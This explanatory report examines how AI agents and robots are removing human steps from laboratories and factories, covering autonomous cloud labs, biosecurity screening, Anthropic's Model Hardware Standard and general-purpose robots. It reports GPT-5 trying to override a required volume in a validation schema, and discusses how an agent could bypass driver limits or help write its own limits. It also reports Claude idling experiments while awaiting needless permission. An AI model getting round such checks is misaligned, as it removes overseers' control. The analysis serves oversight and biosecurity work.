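The European Union, meanwhile, has postponed its own requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under its AI Act of 2024, one requirement is that people must be able to oversee these systems while they are in use. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days before that date and delayed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical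 devices and machinery.

A Council of the European Union text cites delays in preparing the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Waiting for those standards is reasonable, and the National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the change for a broad pause in regulation. But the AI Act won't require human oversight of AI systems that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure until sixteen months later than planned. Other laws may require it, and some companies will provide it voluntarily.

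## Laboratories that run experiments on remote instruction

Much laboratory work is measuring liquids and carrying samples between machines. Most of these human steps are incidental inefficiencies, since nobody outside the lab would object to their removal, and engineers have been removing them for decades. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* describes an early success, a "robot scientist" called Adam, which generated hypotheses about yeast metabolism and tested them with automated equipment. Adam's developers reported its discoveries in 2009. In 2015 its successor, Eve, identified an anticancer compound that might also work against malaria.

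Commercial cloud labs now sell automated experiments to outside customers. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs one in Boston. OpenAI and Ginkgo made it autonomous by letting GPT-5, a language model OpenAI released in August 2025, choose the experiments.

### From a request to a result

The aim was to make a protein more cheaply. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, worked on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Their test protein glows green, so a machine can tell from the brightness how much of it there is. A single batch went roughly like this:

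1. OpenAI staff ask GPT-5 for designs that lower the cost per gram. (Human step.)
2. GPT-5 designs a plate, a plastic tray with 384 tiny wells. Each plate tests 78 mixtures four times, alongside controls.
3. A validation schema, which is a program that lists the permitted ingredients, volumes and layouts, rejects designs that the lab could not run.
4. Ginkgo's Catalyst software turns the design into instructions for the machines.
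5. Staff prepare the ingredients and load them, along with empty plates. (Human steps.)
6. A MultiFlo FX bulk dispenser, an Echo 525 acoustic dispenser and a Bravo liquid handler fill the wells.
7. A PHERAstar plate reader checks that the ingredients arrived.
8. A SteriStore incubator keeps the plate warm, usually for 20 hours.
9. A Spark plate reader measures the glow. Software calculates the protein yields and returns them to GPT-5, which writes a notebook entry and designs the next plates.
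10. Staff unload the used materials. (Human step.)

Each instrument sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates between the carts. WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) compares the track to an oversized toy train set.

Staff can do the loading and unloading without reading GPT-5's experimental design. Their work can delay an experiment, but they may have little chance of recognising a harmful one.

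### Six rounds in six months

GPT-5 designed 480 plates over six rounds, testing 29,527 different mixtures in six months. The paper also gives totals of more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures but doesn't explain the difference. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports the larger number of mixtures and a period of two months, but the paper gives two months as the time for the last three rounds alone.

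| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 starts without any earlier results; staff reformulate some ingredients after it notes inconsistent readings |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 uses the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Staff begin adding ingredients that GPT-5 suggested |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 gets a computer, internet access and a paper on the previous best result; staff improve the DNA template and the bacterial extract |
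| 5 | 62 | Similar approach to round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | Staff select designs by scoring GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that experts wrote |

The cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 that Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford had reported. It also produced 27% more protein per litre. Jewett told Scientific American that the result was "a pretty big deal".

The schema worked well as a filter. GPT-5 had to produce twice as many designs as the lab needed because some failed validation, but only two of the 480 plates that the lab ran were fundamentally flawed. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override a required volume to make room for more ingredients, and staff then tightened the schema. The other had a unit-conversion error that left only two sugars in the wells. A technician filling the wells by hand might have questioned that design, but the robots filled and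 incubated the plate because the schema checked only whether they could run it.

GPT-5's contribution to the saving is less clear. Performance jumped in round 4, when GPT-5 received new tools and staff improved two of the main ingredients, so the study can't show how much each change contributed. It also had no comparison group, such as Ginkgo's scientists using the same robots with conventional optimisation software. All the authors are current or former employees of the two companies, which paid for the work.

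The headline figures also come from tests that staff did by hand in small tubes. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached it there. The Stanford figure also came from tubes, so tube results were the right ones to compare with it.

### What people still did

The paper describes human intervention as mainly preparing, loading and unloading materials. That is a fair account of running one plate, but its list of contributions shows how much more the project needed:

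- Eight people made batches of the bacterial extract, known as lysate, and seven built the DNA template. Another company then produced the DNA in bulk.
- Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded reagents and consumables, and did the manual experiments.
- Staff ordered new ingredients from GPT-5's suggestions. They left out most of the enzymes it wanted because they couldn't buy them.
- Two people wrote all the protocols that controlled the robots, and four wrote the schema and the software connecting GPT-5 to the lab.
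- Six people monitored the lab remotely.

Ginkgo's founders also told WKNO that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints.

Much of this work doesn't have to be repeated for every experiment. Once somebody has written a protocol, for example, the lab can use it for hundreds of plates. The first three rounds covered 242 plates and took about four months, while the last three covered 238 plates and took two months. Some of the extra time may have gone into getting started, which later users of the same set-up wouldn't have to repeat.

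### How much of the time was biology

The 20-hour incubation probably sets a minimum time for each round, since adding staff or computers won't make the reactions run faster. If all the plates in each round had incubated side by side, six rounds would have needed only five days of incubation, or about 3% of the six months. The paper doesn't break down the rest of the time, which includes filling and reading plates, preparing materials and making the improvements in the table.

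Those 20 hours varied somewhat. When the lab was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours, so queuing added as much as ten hours to an already automated process. Some other plates spent only six hours in a different incubator, which shook them. The minimum time for a physical step therefore depends on the method, and a lab can sometimes reduce it by changing the method.

### An AI system that writes the robots' instructions

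AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in China, writes the code that controls the robots, a job that Ginkgo's staff did themselves. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version with six agents based on language models. A user types a request in ordinary language. A planning agent drafts a procedure, using another agent to search the scientific literature and a third to check which reagents are in stock. A programming agent writes the control code, and an execution agent runs it when the instruments are free and checks the results. If the results are disappointing, the sixth agent suggests what to change and the planning agent tries again.

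The programming agent first uses each instrument's documentation to define a few simple commands for operating it. For a thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples, the commands are "set temperature" and "start". When the researchers withheld these descriptions, the agent wrote only abstract pseudocode that no machine could run.

In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking in DNA and read it back. The run took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments and 9,365 machine steps, and people intervened only to replenish reagents. According to Nakamura (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, in the version that *Nature* published in November 2026, AutoDNA carried out 11,382 machine operations with more than 20 types of equipment and recovered the data without error. Nakamura notes that people still restock supplies and maintain the machines, and that the lab was already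 equipped for these experiments.

Saving and reloading one sentence took a week, which is slow. But the result is the strongest evidence so far about reducing human steps, because thousands of operations ran in a row without anybody approving or adjusting them.

AutoDNA can also shorten queues like those that held up plates at Ginkgo. In one test, three users submitted requests at the same time, and two of the experiments needed the same heater. The agents rewrote the code for one to use a thermal cycler instead, and all three experiments finished in 304 minutes. Running them one after another would have taken 473 minutes.

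### Less tidy results

Both labs had prepared their equipment for a known kind of experiment. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States instead tried varied tasks with AutoLabs, which turns a typed description of an experiment into instructions for a commercial chemistry robot called Big Kahuna. The five experiments in *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) ranged from simple calibration samples to timed reactions on more than one plate.

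The robot fully executed two of the five experiments, according to R&D World, but the final version of AutoLabs wrote instructions that loaded correctly every time for the first four, with occasional problems on the fifth. So a file that loads is weak evidence that the experiment will run to the end.

AutoLabs ran on GPT-4o and o3-mini, both older than GPT-5, so two out of five may understate what a system built in late 2026 could do. On complex tasks, models trained to reason step by step made over 85% less error in chemical quantities than models without that training. Some of the models without it treated a 1% solution as the pure substance.

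AutoLabs also requires a person to verify the steps before the robot starts. An expert who worked with the system improved its results considerably but still missed errors, including omitted stirring commands and an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, its procedures were less accurate than when it was told to use its best judgement. A lab with results like these has a reason to drop the non-expert's step, since quality would improve. But the lab would lose a check if that person was also the one who might have asked what the experiment was for.

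MGI Tech, which sells laboratory automation, and Shanghai AI Laboratory developed ProtoPilot, a more recent system with higher scores. They built a benchmark of 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology, and ProtoPilot passed 89.5% of the checks on turning a written procedure into code. For Opentrons robots it passed 88%, compared with 32% for a rival tool, OpenTrons-AI. These are pass rates for code, so they are closer to AutoLabs' loading figures than to its two completed experiments. The developers also ran physical tests and used the results to correct the system's procedures. MGI Tech says it is aiming for laboratories that run unattended around the clock.

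If a plan needed ten different procedures, each with an independent 89.5% chance of working the first time, the whole plan would succeed on the first attempt only about a third of the time. An AI system can try again, but in a physical lab each new attempt uses materials and machine time, and gives staff another chance to notice something.

Less specialised laboratories can still run unattended only for short periods. *AgentChemist* (2026) reports up to eight hours of titration and solid weighing without human intervention. *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, a survey, finds that most systems only write protocols or analyse data, while human experts largely control the experiments.

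People also have to check whether the results are right. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, warns of silent failures, contamination and mixed-up samples. Researchers at A-Lab, an autonomous materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported in *Nature* in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. Such checking limits how fast legitimate scientists can work. Someone planning harm also needs to know whether an experiment has worked, but doesn't have to convince anybody else.

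### Checks on customers and DNA orders

Cloud labs and DNA suppliers can apply controls when an order arrives. RAND, an American research organisation, identified 15 organisations running cloud labs in five countries in 2025, and a companion commentary proposed a consortium to share screening methods and standards for checking customers. Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* that automated labs have not yet developed voluntary screening norms like those of companies that make DNA to order.

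Researchers interviewed 21 people, including lab operators and biosecurity experts, in late 2025. Commercial labs mostly ran standard procedures for drug and biotechnology companies. Most of the operators and biosecurity experts did not believe that current labs could produce pathogens without extensive work by on-site staff. Nobody has formally tested this, and the researchers call their estimate of low risk very uncertain.

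They propose classifying labs by latent capability, meaning what a lab could make if somebody took control of it, and matching customer checks to that capability. A lab that can't work with living organisms, viruses or genetic material would need no extra checks. One that can would at least confirm each customer's identity, for instance through an institutional email address. The most capable labs would also check customers against watchlists and share alerts about suspicious ones. American rules instead focus on the dangerous organisms and toxins that a lab knowingly handles, so a lab with powerful equipment and only harmless materials can fall outside them.

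Screening of DNA orders is further along, but the researchers wrote in July 2026 that it still rests on voluntary norms in the United States. The country has no single law covering biosafety and biosecurity. It has binding rules for a list of dangerous agents and otherwise relies on a mix of agency regulations, funding conditions and guidance. Many DNA suppliers screen the sequences that customers order, and doing so hasn't damaged their business. But a refused customer can try a supplier that doesn't screen, and the screening doesn't cover physical samples that customers send to a lab. The proposal therefore puts checks at the labs as well as at their suppliers.

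Cloud labs could also make oversight easier. The same checks are simpler to apply at a few monitored labs than at thousands of university benches, and a cloud lab receives every request in a form that software can record and compare. Smith, Hanke and colleagues expect security to be far easier to build in now than to add later.

For now, some of the protection comes from staff who happen to be there. The researchers think these staff would probably notice an unfamiliar type of experiment. Like the salesperson who phones a customer about an odd order, this check exists partly because the automation is incomplete. As labs take on more work with fewer people, each person will have more experiments to watch.

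### Whether robots replace hands-on skill

A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues in 2026 suggests that practical skill has been an obstacle. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the others. That is about four people against five, so we can conclude very little from the difference. The more informative result is that about 94% of the participants failed, with or without AI advice. Newer models may give better advice, but there seems to be no comparable trial with models from 2026.

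An automated lab removes this obstacle for procedures it already runs, because the customer does no lab work by hand. For a new procedure, it mostly shifts the obstacle to the lab's staff, who supply the labor and know-how. Operators told Smith, Hanke and colleagues that setting up a new procedure still takes a great deal of human effort and unwritten practical knowledge. Unlike a novice working unobserved at home, one who asks a cloud lab for something unusual has to explain it to professionals, who can refuse.

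That protection lasts only as long as people are needed for the set-up work. AutoDNA already writes its own control code, and its developers want to serve users without specialist training. The novice trial measured how well people carry out advice, so it is also a poor guide to what an AI system could do by operating the robots directly. In the AutoLabs tests, the system did better when it had no novice to consult.

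## Connecting AI agents to machines

Before an AI system can run a set of robots, someone has to connect them to it and to each other. Engineers call this integration. Ginkgo's staff had to do it before GPT-5 could run any plates, and Anthropic estimates that it typically takes a laboratory or factory weeks or even months.

### Why joining machines takes so long

Each instrument tends to come with its maker's own software. *Model Hardware Standard*, a blog post by the technology company noze, describes how researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wanted a robotic arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader to work together, with cameras monitoring them. The arm read its commands from files that another program saved in a particular folder. The liquid handler could be controlled only through an old Windows scripting method, and the plate reader had no programming interface, only buttons on a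 screen. The equipment was spread over three computers, and a vendor would usually need several weeks to connect it.

If every pair of instruments needs its own translator, n instruments need n(n − 1)/2 translators, or 45 for ten instruments. With a common interface, each instrument needs only one driver, so adding an eleventh takes one more driver instead of ten more translators. Few laboratories connect every pair, so the real saving is smaller. At the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, a common interface cut the time researchers needed to add a camera to one of their microscopes from days to minutes.

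Integration work is an incidental inefficiency, since probably only the people paid to do it would object if it vanished. Like writing protocols, it mostly needs doing only once, so it does little to slow a plan that can use a laboratory somebody has already connected. The work may also provide an accidental check, because a specialist who spends three weeks connecting a laboratory's machines is likely to learn what they are for.

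Engineers can avoid some of this work by having a robot use unmodified instruments. *LAP* (2026), a proposal for a common protocol between agents and instruments, argues that this approach still requires drivers. It also cites an earlier system in which each of 18 tools needed its own integration.

### How the Model Hardware Standard works

On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common way for AI agents to operate physical devices. It began as a collaboration with Janelia, and other companies' AI models can use it too. Connecting a device goes roughly like this:

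1. Somebody installs a driver, which is software that translates between a computer and the device. MHS drivers use simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature).
2. The driver makes the device discoverable on the network in a standard format, so that agents can find it.
3. The user adds notes in ordinary language about things the code doesn't reveal, such as the weight of a robot arm. An agent can also interview the user and write the notes.
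4. The driver turns the notes into a reference file, which lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce.
5. The agent controls the device through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, Anthropic's earlier standard for connecting AI models to software), through typed commands, or through stored code.

Stored code lets machines run faster than a language model can reason. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see how the beam moved, and tried again until it understood the controls. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

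A test that didn't involve MHS suggests how much time this can save. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. New controls let it change the arms' speed and send several commands without pausing to reason after each one. It then succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so a better connection can shorten an action chain without a better model.

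### Results from the first users

Every published result for MHS comes from Anthropic or the partners it chose. The blog post *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* found no independent security evaluation.

The most detailed trial was at QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers. Its machines depend on lasers held at very precise frequencies. When a laser loses its frequency, the computer stops until somebody restores the frequency, and at night this could mean an expert driving to the laboratory. QuEra gave Claude a test laser and asked it to write a better recovery program. One instance of Claude proposed a change, another wrote it into the program, a third ran the new version on the laser and a fourth read the results. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times overnight.

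| Method | Successful recoveries | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Expert at the machine | Not reported | 5–10 minutes, plus any journey |
| QuEra's earlier script | 58% | About 150 seconds |
| Script written by Claude | 99.3% (695 of 700) | About 1–14 seconds |

In the 700 trials, QuEra caused seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, without telling the script which one had occurred. According to QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026), the script never falsely reported success. The laser also lost its frequency on its own 43 times during the pilot and recovered each time. These results come from one test system, so they may not apply to QuEra's other machines.

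The time saved in development is less certain. QuEra reports that four specialists spent two to three weeks on the earlier script, while Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that it took months, and Anthropic's own account reportedly does too.

QuEra's finished script replaces the expert's night-time visit. It is an ordinary program that engineers can inspect in advance, and no AI model makes decisions while it runs. People reviewed each step of the development, and a laser specialist more than once stopped Claude from pursuing an idea that looked right but wasn't. Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical equipment. It also often waited for permission before doing anything it considered even slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle all night because nobody was there to answer.

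At Carnegie Mellon, connecting the equipment took about eight hours, including building a driver that operated the plate reader through its on-screen buttons. Experiments then ran about three times as fast. The researchers also tested six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any hardware moved.

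Six successes are weak evidence of reliability. A system that blocked 61% of such faults would block six in a row about one time in twenty. The faults were also ordinary accidents, not attempts by an agent to get around a limit.

At the drug company Genentech, Claude ran a test that measures protein concentration. When bubbles in a thick solution caused an error, Claude retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into reusable instructions. Writing down what people know can therefore remove steps that needed a human only for that knowledge.

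Accounts of these trials can leave out human steps. Tetsuwan Scientific, which automates biology laboratories, used MHS in a system that spotted bubbles in a tube and arranged for a centrifuge to remove them. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* compares Anthropic's account, in which the agent found a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands, with Tetsuwan's, which adds that the system messaged a person to carry the sample to the centrifuge and back.

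### What an agent adds to older standards

Engineers had common standards for machines long before MHS. SiLA 2, which dates from 2018, lets laboratory instruments find one another on a network and describe their functions in a form that software can read. OPC UA does a similar job for industrial equipment and gained an extension for laboratory devices in January 2024. The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a widely used framework for connecting the parts of a robot's software.

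New systems can build on these standards. *UniLabOS* (2025) describes laboratory software that gives agents one interface to devices that communicate through ROS 2, OPC UA and several other methods, such as the serial cable on an old heater. An agent can send the same kind of command to each device, and the software translates it into the form that device uses.

The older standards mostly served programs that chose from a fixed set of planned actions, such as repeating a measurement if the first reading was too low. An agent can choose an action that nobody planned, so it needs facts an engineer would once have looked up in a manual, such as the weight of a robot arm, and limits on actions its users didn't foresee. Designers of a rival protocol criticise SiLA 2 for having no way to attach physical safety limits to each function. They have an interest in finding fault with it, and the published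 trials don't establish that agents work better with MHS than with SiLA 2.

AI agents may also reduce the work of integrating machines, even if laboratories never agree on a standard. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 contest between two teams of Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts. Each team had to make a robot dog perform a set of tasks. The team that could use Claude did more, and did it faster, than the team that had only the internet.

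### One place to enforce limits

A common interface removes weeks of work that slowed AI systems down and gives people one place to restrict them. If every command passes through a driver, the driver can block a dangerous one regardless of how the agent arrived at it. Virginie Ruetten, a scientist at Janelia, reports that MHS stops an agent from accidentally bleaching a sample with too much laser power. QuEra describes limits and emergency stops that work independently of the AI model.

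This works only if the agent has no other way to control the machine. Carnegie Mellon's plate reader, for example, still has its on-screen buttons, and an agent with full access to that computer might be able to press them without using the driver.

The limits also mainly protect equipment. A maximum speed makes a robot arm safer to stand near but doesn't restrict what the arm carries. A liquid handler can stay within every limit while mixing something dangerous, so a laboratory still has to check what its customers want to make.

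*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act outside a chat window, notes that a driver can't determine accurate limits on its own or guarantee that the notes about a device are complete. It recommends emergency stops that don't depend on the model and permanent records that link each command to its purpose. Those records could help people notice a harmful pattern across many ordinary commands.

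Other systems put a review at the same point. *PUDA* (2026) describes software that lets agents choose experiments but sends commands to the hardware only through drivers people have reviewed. In the system behind *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), a researcher must approve each change an agent makes to an instrument. Frequent approval requests could cause the same fatigue as in Claude Code. Reviewing a driver once, before use, avoids that problem but can't catch a harmful experiment made up of permitted commands.

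### Who sets the limits, and who can change them

In MHS, the driver produces its limits from notes that users can write. Manufacturers may also write these notes, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Tests New Way For Claude To Work With Robots* gives the example of a vendor restricting the speed and angles of a heavy arm. If a user lets an agent write the notes after an interview, the agent may help write limits that will later apply to it. A manufacturer or engineer could reduce that risk by checking the file and preventing the agent from editing it.

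Someone must also decide which choices the agent may make within the limits. At Carnegie Mellon, an agent judged that its first results were too poor to use, threw away the plate and repeated the experiment with the highest concentration halved. It did this without human approval, as the researchers had designed the workflow to allow. In a University of Washington laboratory that used the same standard, MHS, an agent watched a DNA-copying reaction and asked a researcher whether to stop it.

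Digital Trends reported that Anthropic had announced no governance model, and noze noted the lack of a written security model. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether a technician in a hurry, or the agent itself, could raise a limit once it is in place.

An accident that didn't involve an AI agent shows why this matters. In September 2025, NASA's 70-metre antenna at Goldstone, California, rotated too far while tracking a spacecraft. According to NASA (2026), the antenna had stopped repeatedly at its limits, and operators trying to find out why inadvertently bypassed software and hardware safeguards. The last mechanical safeguard didn't work because an earlier, undocumented incident had damaged it. When water from broken pipes flooded the base, the operators tried to move the antenna to its safe position, which turned it further the wrong way.

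European law may soon require outside checks on some of these limits. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers AI-based safety functions. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a file restricting a robot arm's speed might count as one, in which case the manufacturer's own declaration of safety might not be enough for high-risk machines. This is the news site's interpretation, and a file of fixed limits might not count as AI.

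Anthropic intends to make MHS open source but has given no date. On 20 November 2026 its website still described a research preview with a waiting list, and there is no sign of a public release. Anthropic gave its earlier standard, MCP, to a new body within the Linux Foundation, saying this would keep it neutral and open, and it could do the same with MHS. If MHS were open source, outsiders could examine how the drivers enforce their limits, but anyone could also write a driver without them. A limit that has to hold against the machine's own user therefore needs to be built into the machine, so that changing the driver doesn't remove it.

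## General-purpose robots

A common interface can pass commands to any machine that has a driver, but people still carry samples between machines, load plates and stock shelves. Engineers could build a machine for any of these jobs, but each job is usually too small to justify the cost.

Suppose a laboratory has twenty odd jobs like these, each taking half an hour a week. Twenty specialized machines would each sit idle more than 99% of the time. One robot that could do all twenty jobs would be busy for ten hours a week and might be worth buying. A general-purpose robot, meaning one that can do many tasks in places designed for people, therefore matters more for reducing friction than a single-task robot. The steps that people still do after automation tend to be small and varied, and such a robot could take over many of them without anyone rebuilding the room.

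### From camera images to motor commands

Developers now usually control these robots with a vision-language-action model (VLA), an AI model that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one that Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, trained to run several kinds of robot arm. If somebody tells the robot to clean the kitchen, the process goes roughly like this:

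1. Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current images and some from the last few seconds. Sensors supply the position of each joint.
2. A high-level model chooses the next small task, such as opening the fridge door. A person can also choose it.
3. An image generator can draw how the scene should look a few seconds later, for instance with the gripper around the door handle. This supplies details that are hard to put into words.
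4. A vision-language model, which learned from web images and text before anyone connected it to a robot, processes the images and instructions together.
5. A smaller network, the action expert, produces 50 successive motor commands. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a smooth movement.
6. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, which takes half a second or less on most of the robots. The action expert then plans again from new images.

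Because the robot replans so often, it can adjust when a plate slips. General language models are usually too slow for this. In Robocurve's test, for example, Astra took minutes to stand three bottles upright. *Helix*, from the Californian humanoid robot maker Figure, describes another way to combine slow reasoning with fast movement, in which a slower model interprets the scene and a fast one issues commands 200 times a second.

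### How the models learn

Much of the training data comes from teleoperation. A computer records the camera images and the operator's movements, and the model learns to predict what the operator did next. Training in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Even 20,000 hours would take one full-time operator about ten years.

When a robot learns only by copying, a small error can put it in a position that no operator demonstrated, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. Amin and colleagues therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. People label the outcome of each attempt and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second model learns to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, so a sudden drop in the estimate indicates a bad action. The VLA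 then trains on both good and bad actions, labelled as such, and the developers prompt it for good actions when the robot is working. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's output per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

π0.7 also learns from clumsy and failed attempts, which people have scored for quality and marked for mistakes. In a laundry test, performance kept improving as the developers added lower-quality recordings with these labels. Without the labels, the extra recordings could make the robot worse.

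Other training methods need less remote control. According to *Introducing Helix 02*, Figure trained the lowest layer of its control software entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 environments at once. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a plan to collect first-person video of people at home through a partnership with a company that owns over 100,000 residential units. Figure reports that its robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from this kind of video alone.

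People can also teach a robot by talking to it. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that π0.7 succeeded at air-fryer tasks 5% of the time without guidance and 95% of the time when a person gave it step-by-step instructions. Ai and colleagues then trained the high-level model on instructions from such sessions, and the robot performed roughly as well without coaching. Someone who can describe a job may therefore be able to automate it without knowing how to program or operate a robot.

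### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Robots do best in places where they have practised, so tests in new places are the most informative. *π0.5* (2025) tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model of that name in mock homes and three real homes that weren't in its training data. Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four unfamiliar kitchens and two unfamiliar bedrooms, where it followed sequences of three to six instructions much better than the earlier models. Across all its tests, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data. On unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot, it succeeded 60–80% of the time.

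In one of these tests, π0.7 folded shirts with a pair of industrial arms for which the company had collected no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced teleoperators who were also folding shirts with these arms for the first time. This is a fair comparison between two ways of controlling the arms, but a person folding a shirt by hand would hardly ever fail.

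Figure set a stricter test in September 2026, counting a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. Its robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had not trained in, although they had practised the tasks elsewhere. They completed 56% of the trials, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. This suggests that the dataset helped a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the robots improved over the year, and both percentages come from the company itself.

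Better performance can also weaken a check on unusual instructions. Physical Intelligence's earlier models tended to ignore such instructions and do what they had usually done in that setting. To test whether π0.7 did the same, the developers told it to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tray for dirty dishes. It was much more likely than the earlier models to comply, whereas a human cleaner would probably ask why.

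### From success rates to hours without help

Physical Intelligence ran its espresso-making robot for 13 hours straight. A robot running the same model folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

BMW's trial of Figure's earlier humanoid, Figure 02, lasted longer. In 2025 the robot spent about 1,250 hours over ten months placing sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It moved more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. Salvador doesn't report how often somebody had to help the robot, which matters more than the total hours for judging whether it reduces the human steps that slow AI action.

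A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a robot repeats a five-minute task, and a person needs five minutes to put each failure right. Ignoring the time the robot stands idle and any failures that happen at once, the workload would be:

| Success rate | Interventions per hour | Robots one person could look after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 100 |

Raising the share of work that robots do without human help from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the remaining human work. It also changes what the person supervising them sees. Someone who looks after 100 robots goes to the ones that are stuck or have dropped something, and has no reason to visit a robot that is packing a dangerous product without trouble.

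### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, counted 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year (IFR, 2026). The total has more than doubled in seven years, according to The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). China had about 2 million in 2024 and accounted for 54% of that year's installations (IFR, *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*, 2026). Most industrial robots repeat a programmed movement in a fixed place, so these totals are a poor guide to how many could take over an unfamiliar task from a person.

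Humanoids are far scarcer, and estimates of their number differ. For 2025, The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports IFR's count of sales, and Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) reports production figures from the research firm Interact Analysis. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a fourth, from the research firm IDC.

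| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | 2025 | About 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional service use |
| Interact Analysis | 2025 | Over 20,000 | Production |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 | Shipments worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Shipments worldwide |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | Shipments worldwide |
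| A Chinese industry alliance | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese companies |

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, a large Chinese manufacturer, objects to counting its rival Agibot's wheeled models, while the IFR's definition doesn't require legs. For most steps that people now do, arms and hands matter more than legs, unless the building has stairs.

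A shipped robot may also do no useful work. Interact Analysis estimated that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 had gone into real-world use, mostly in small trials. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many buyers were research institutions or companies collecting data to improve AI models. Carmakers were testing between a handful and a few dozen robots in their plants.

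For the first half of 2026, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown by use:

- Entertainment and shows: 33.6%
- Research and producing data: 27%
- Guiding people in public places: 19%
- Manufacturing: 12.8%
- Logistics: 4.9%

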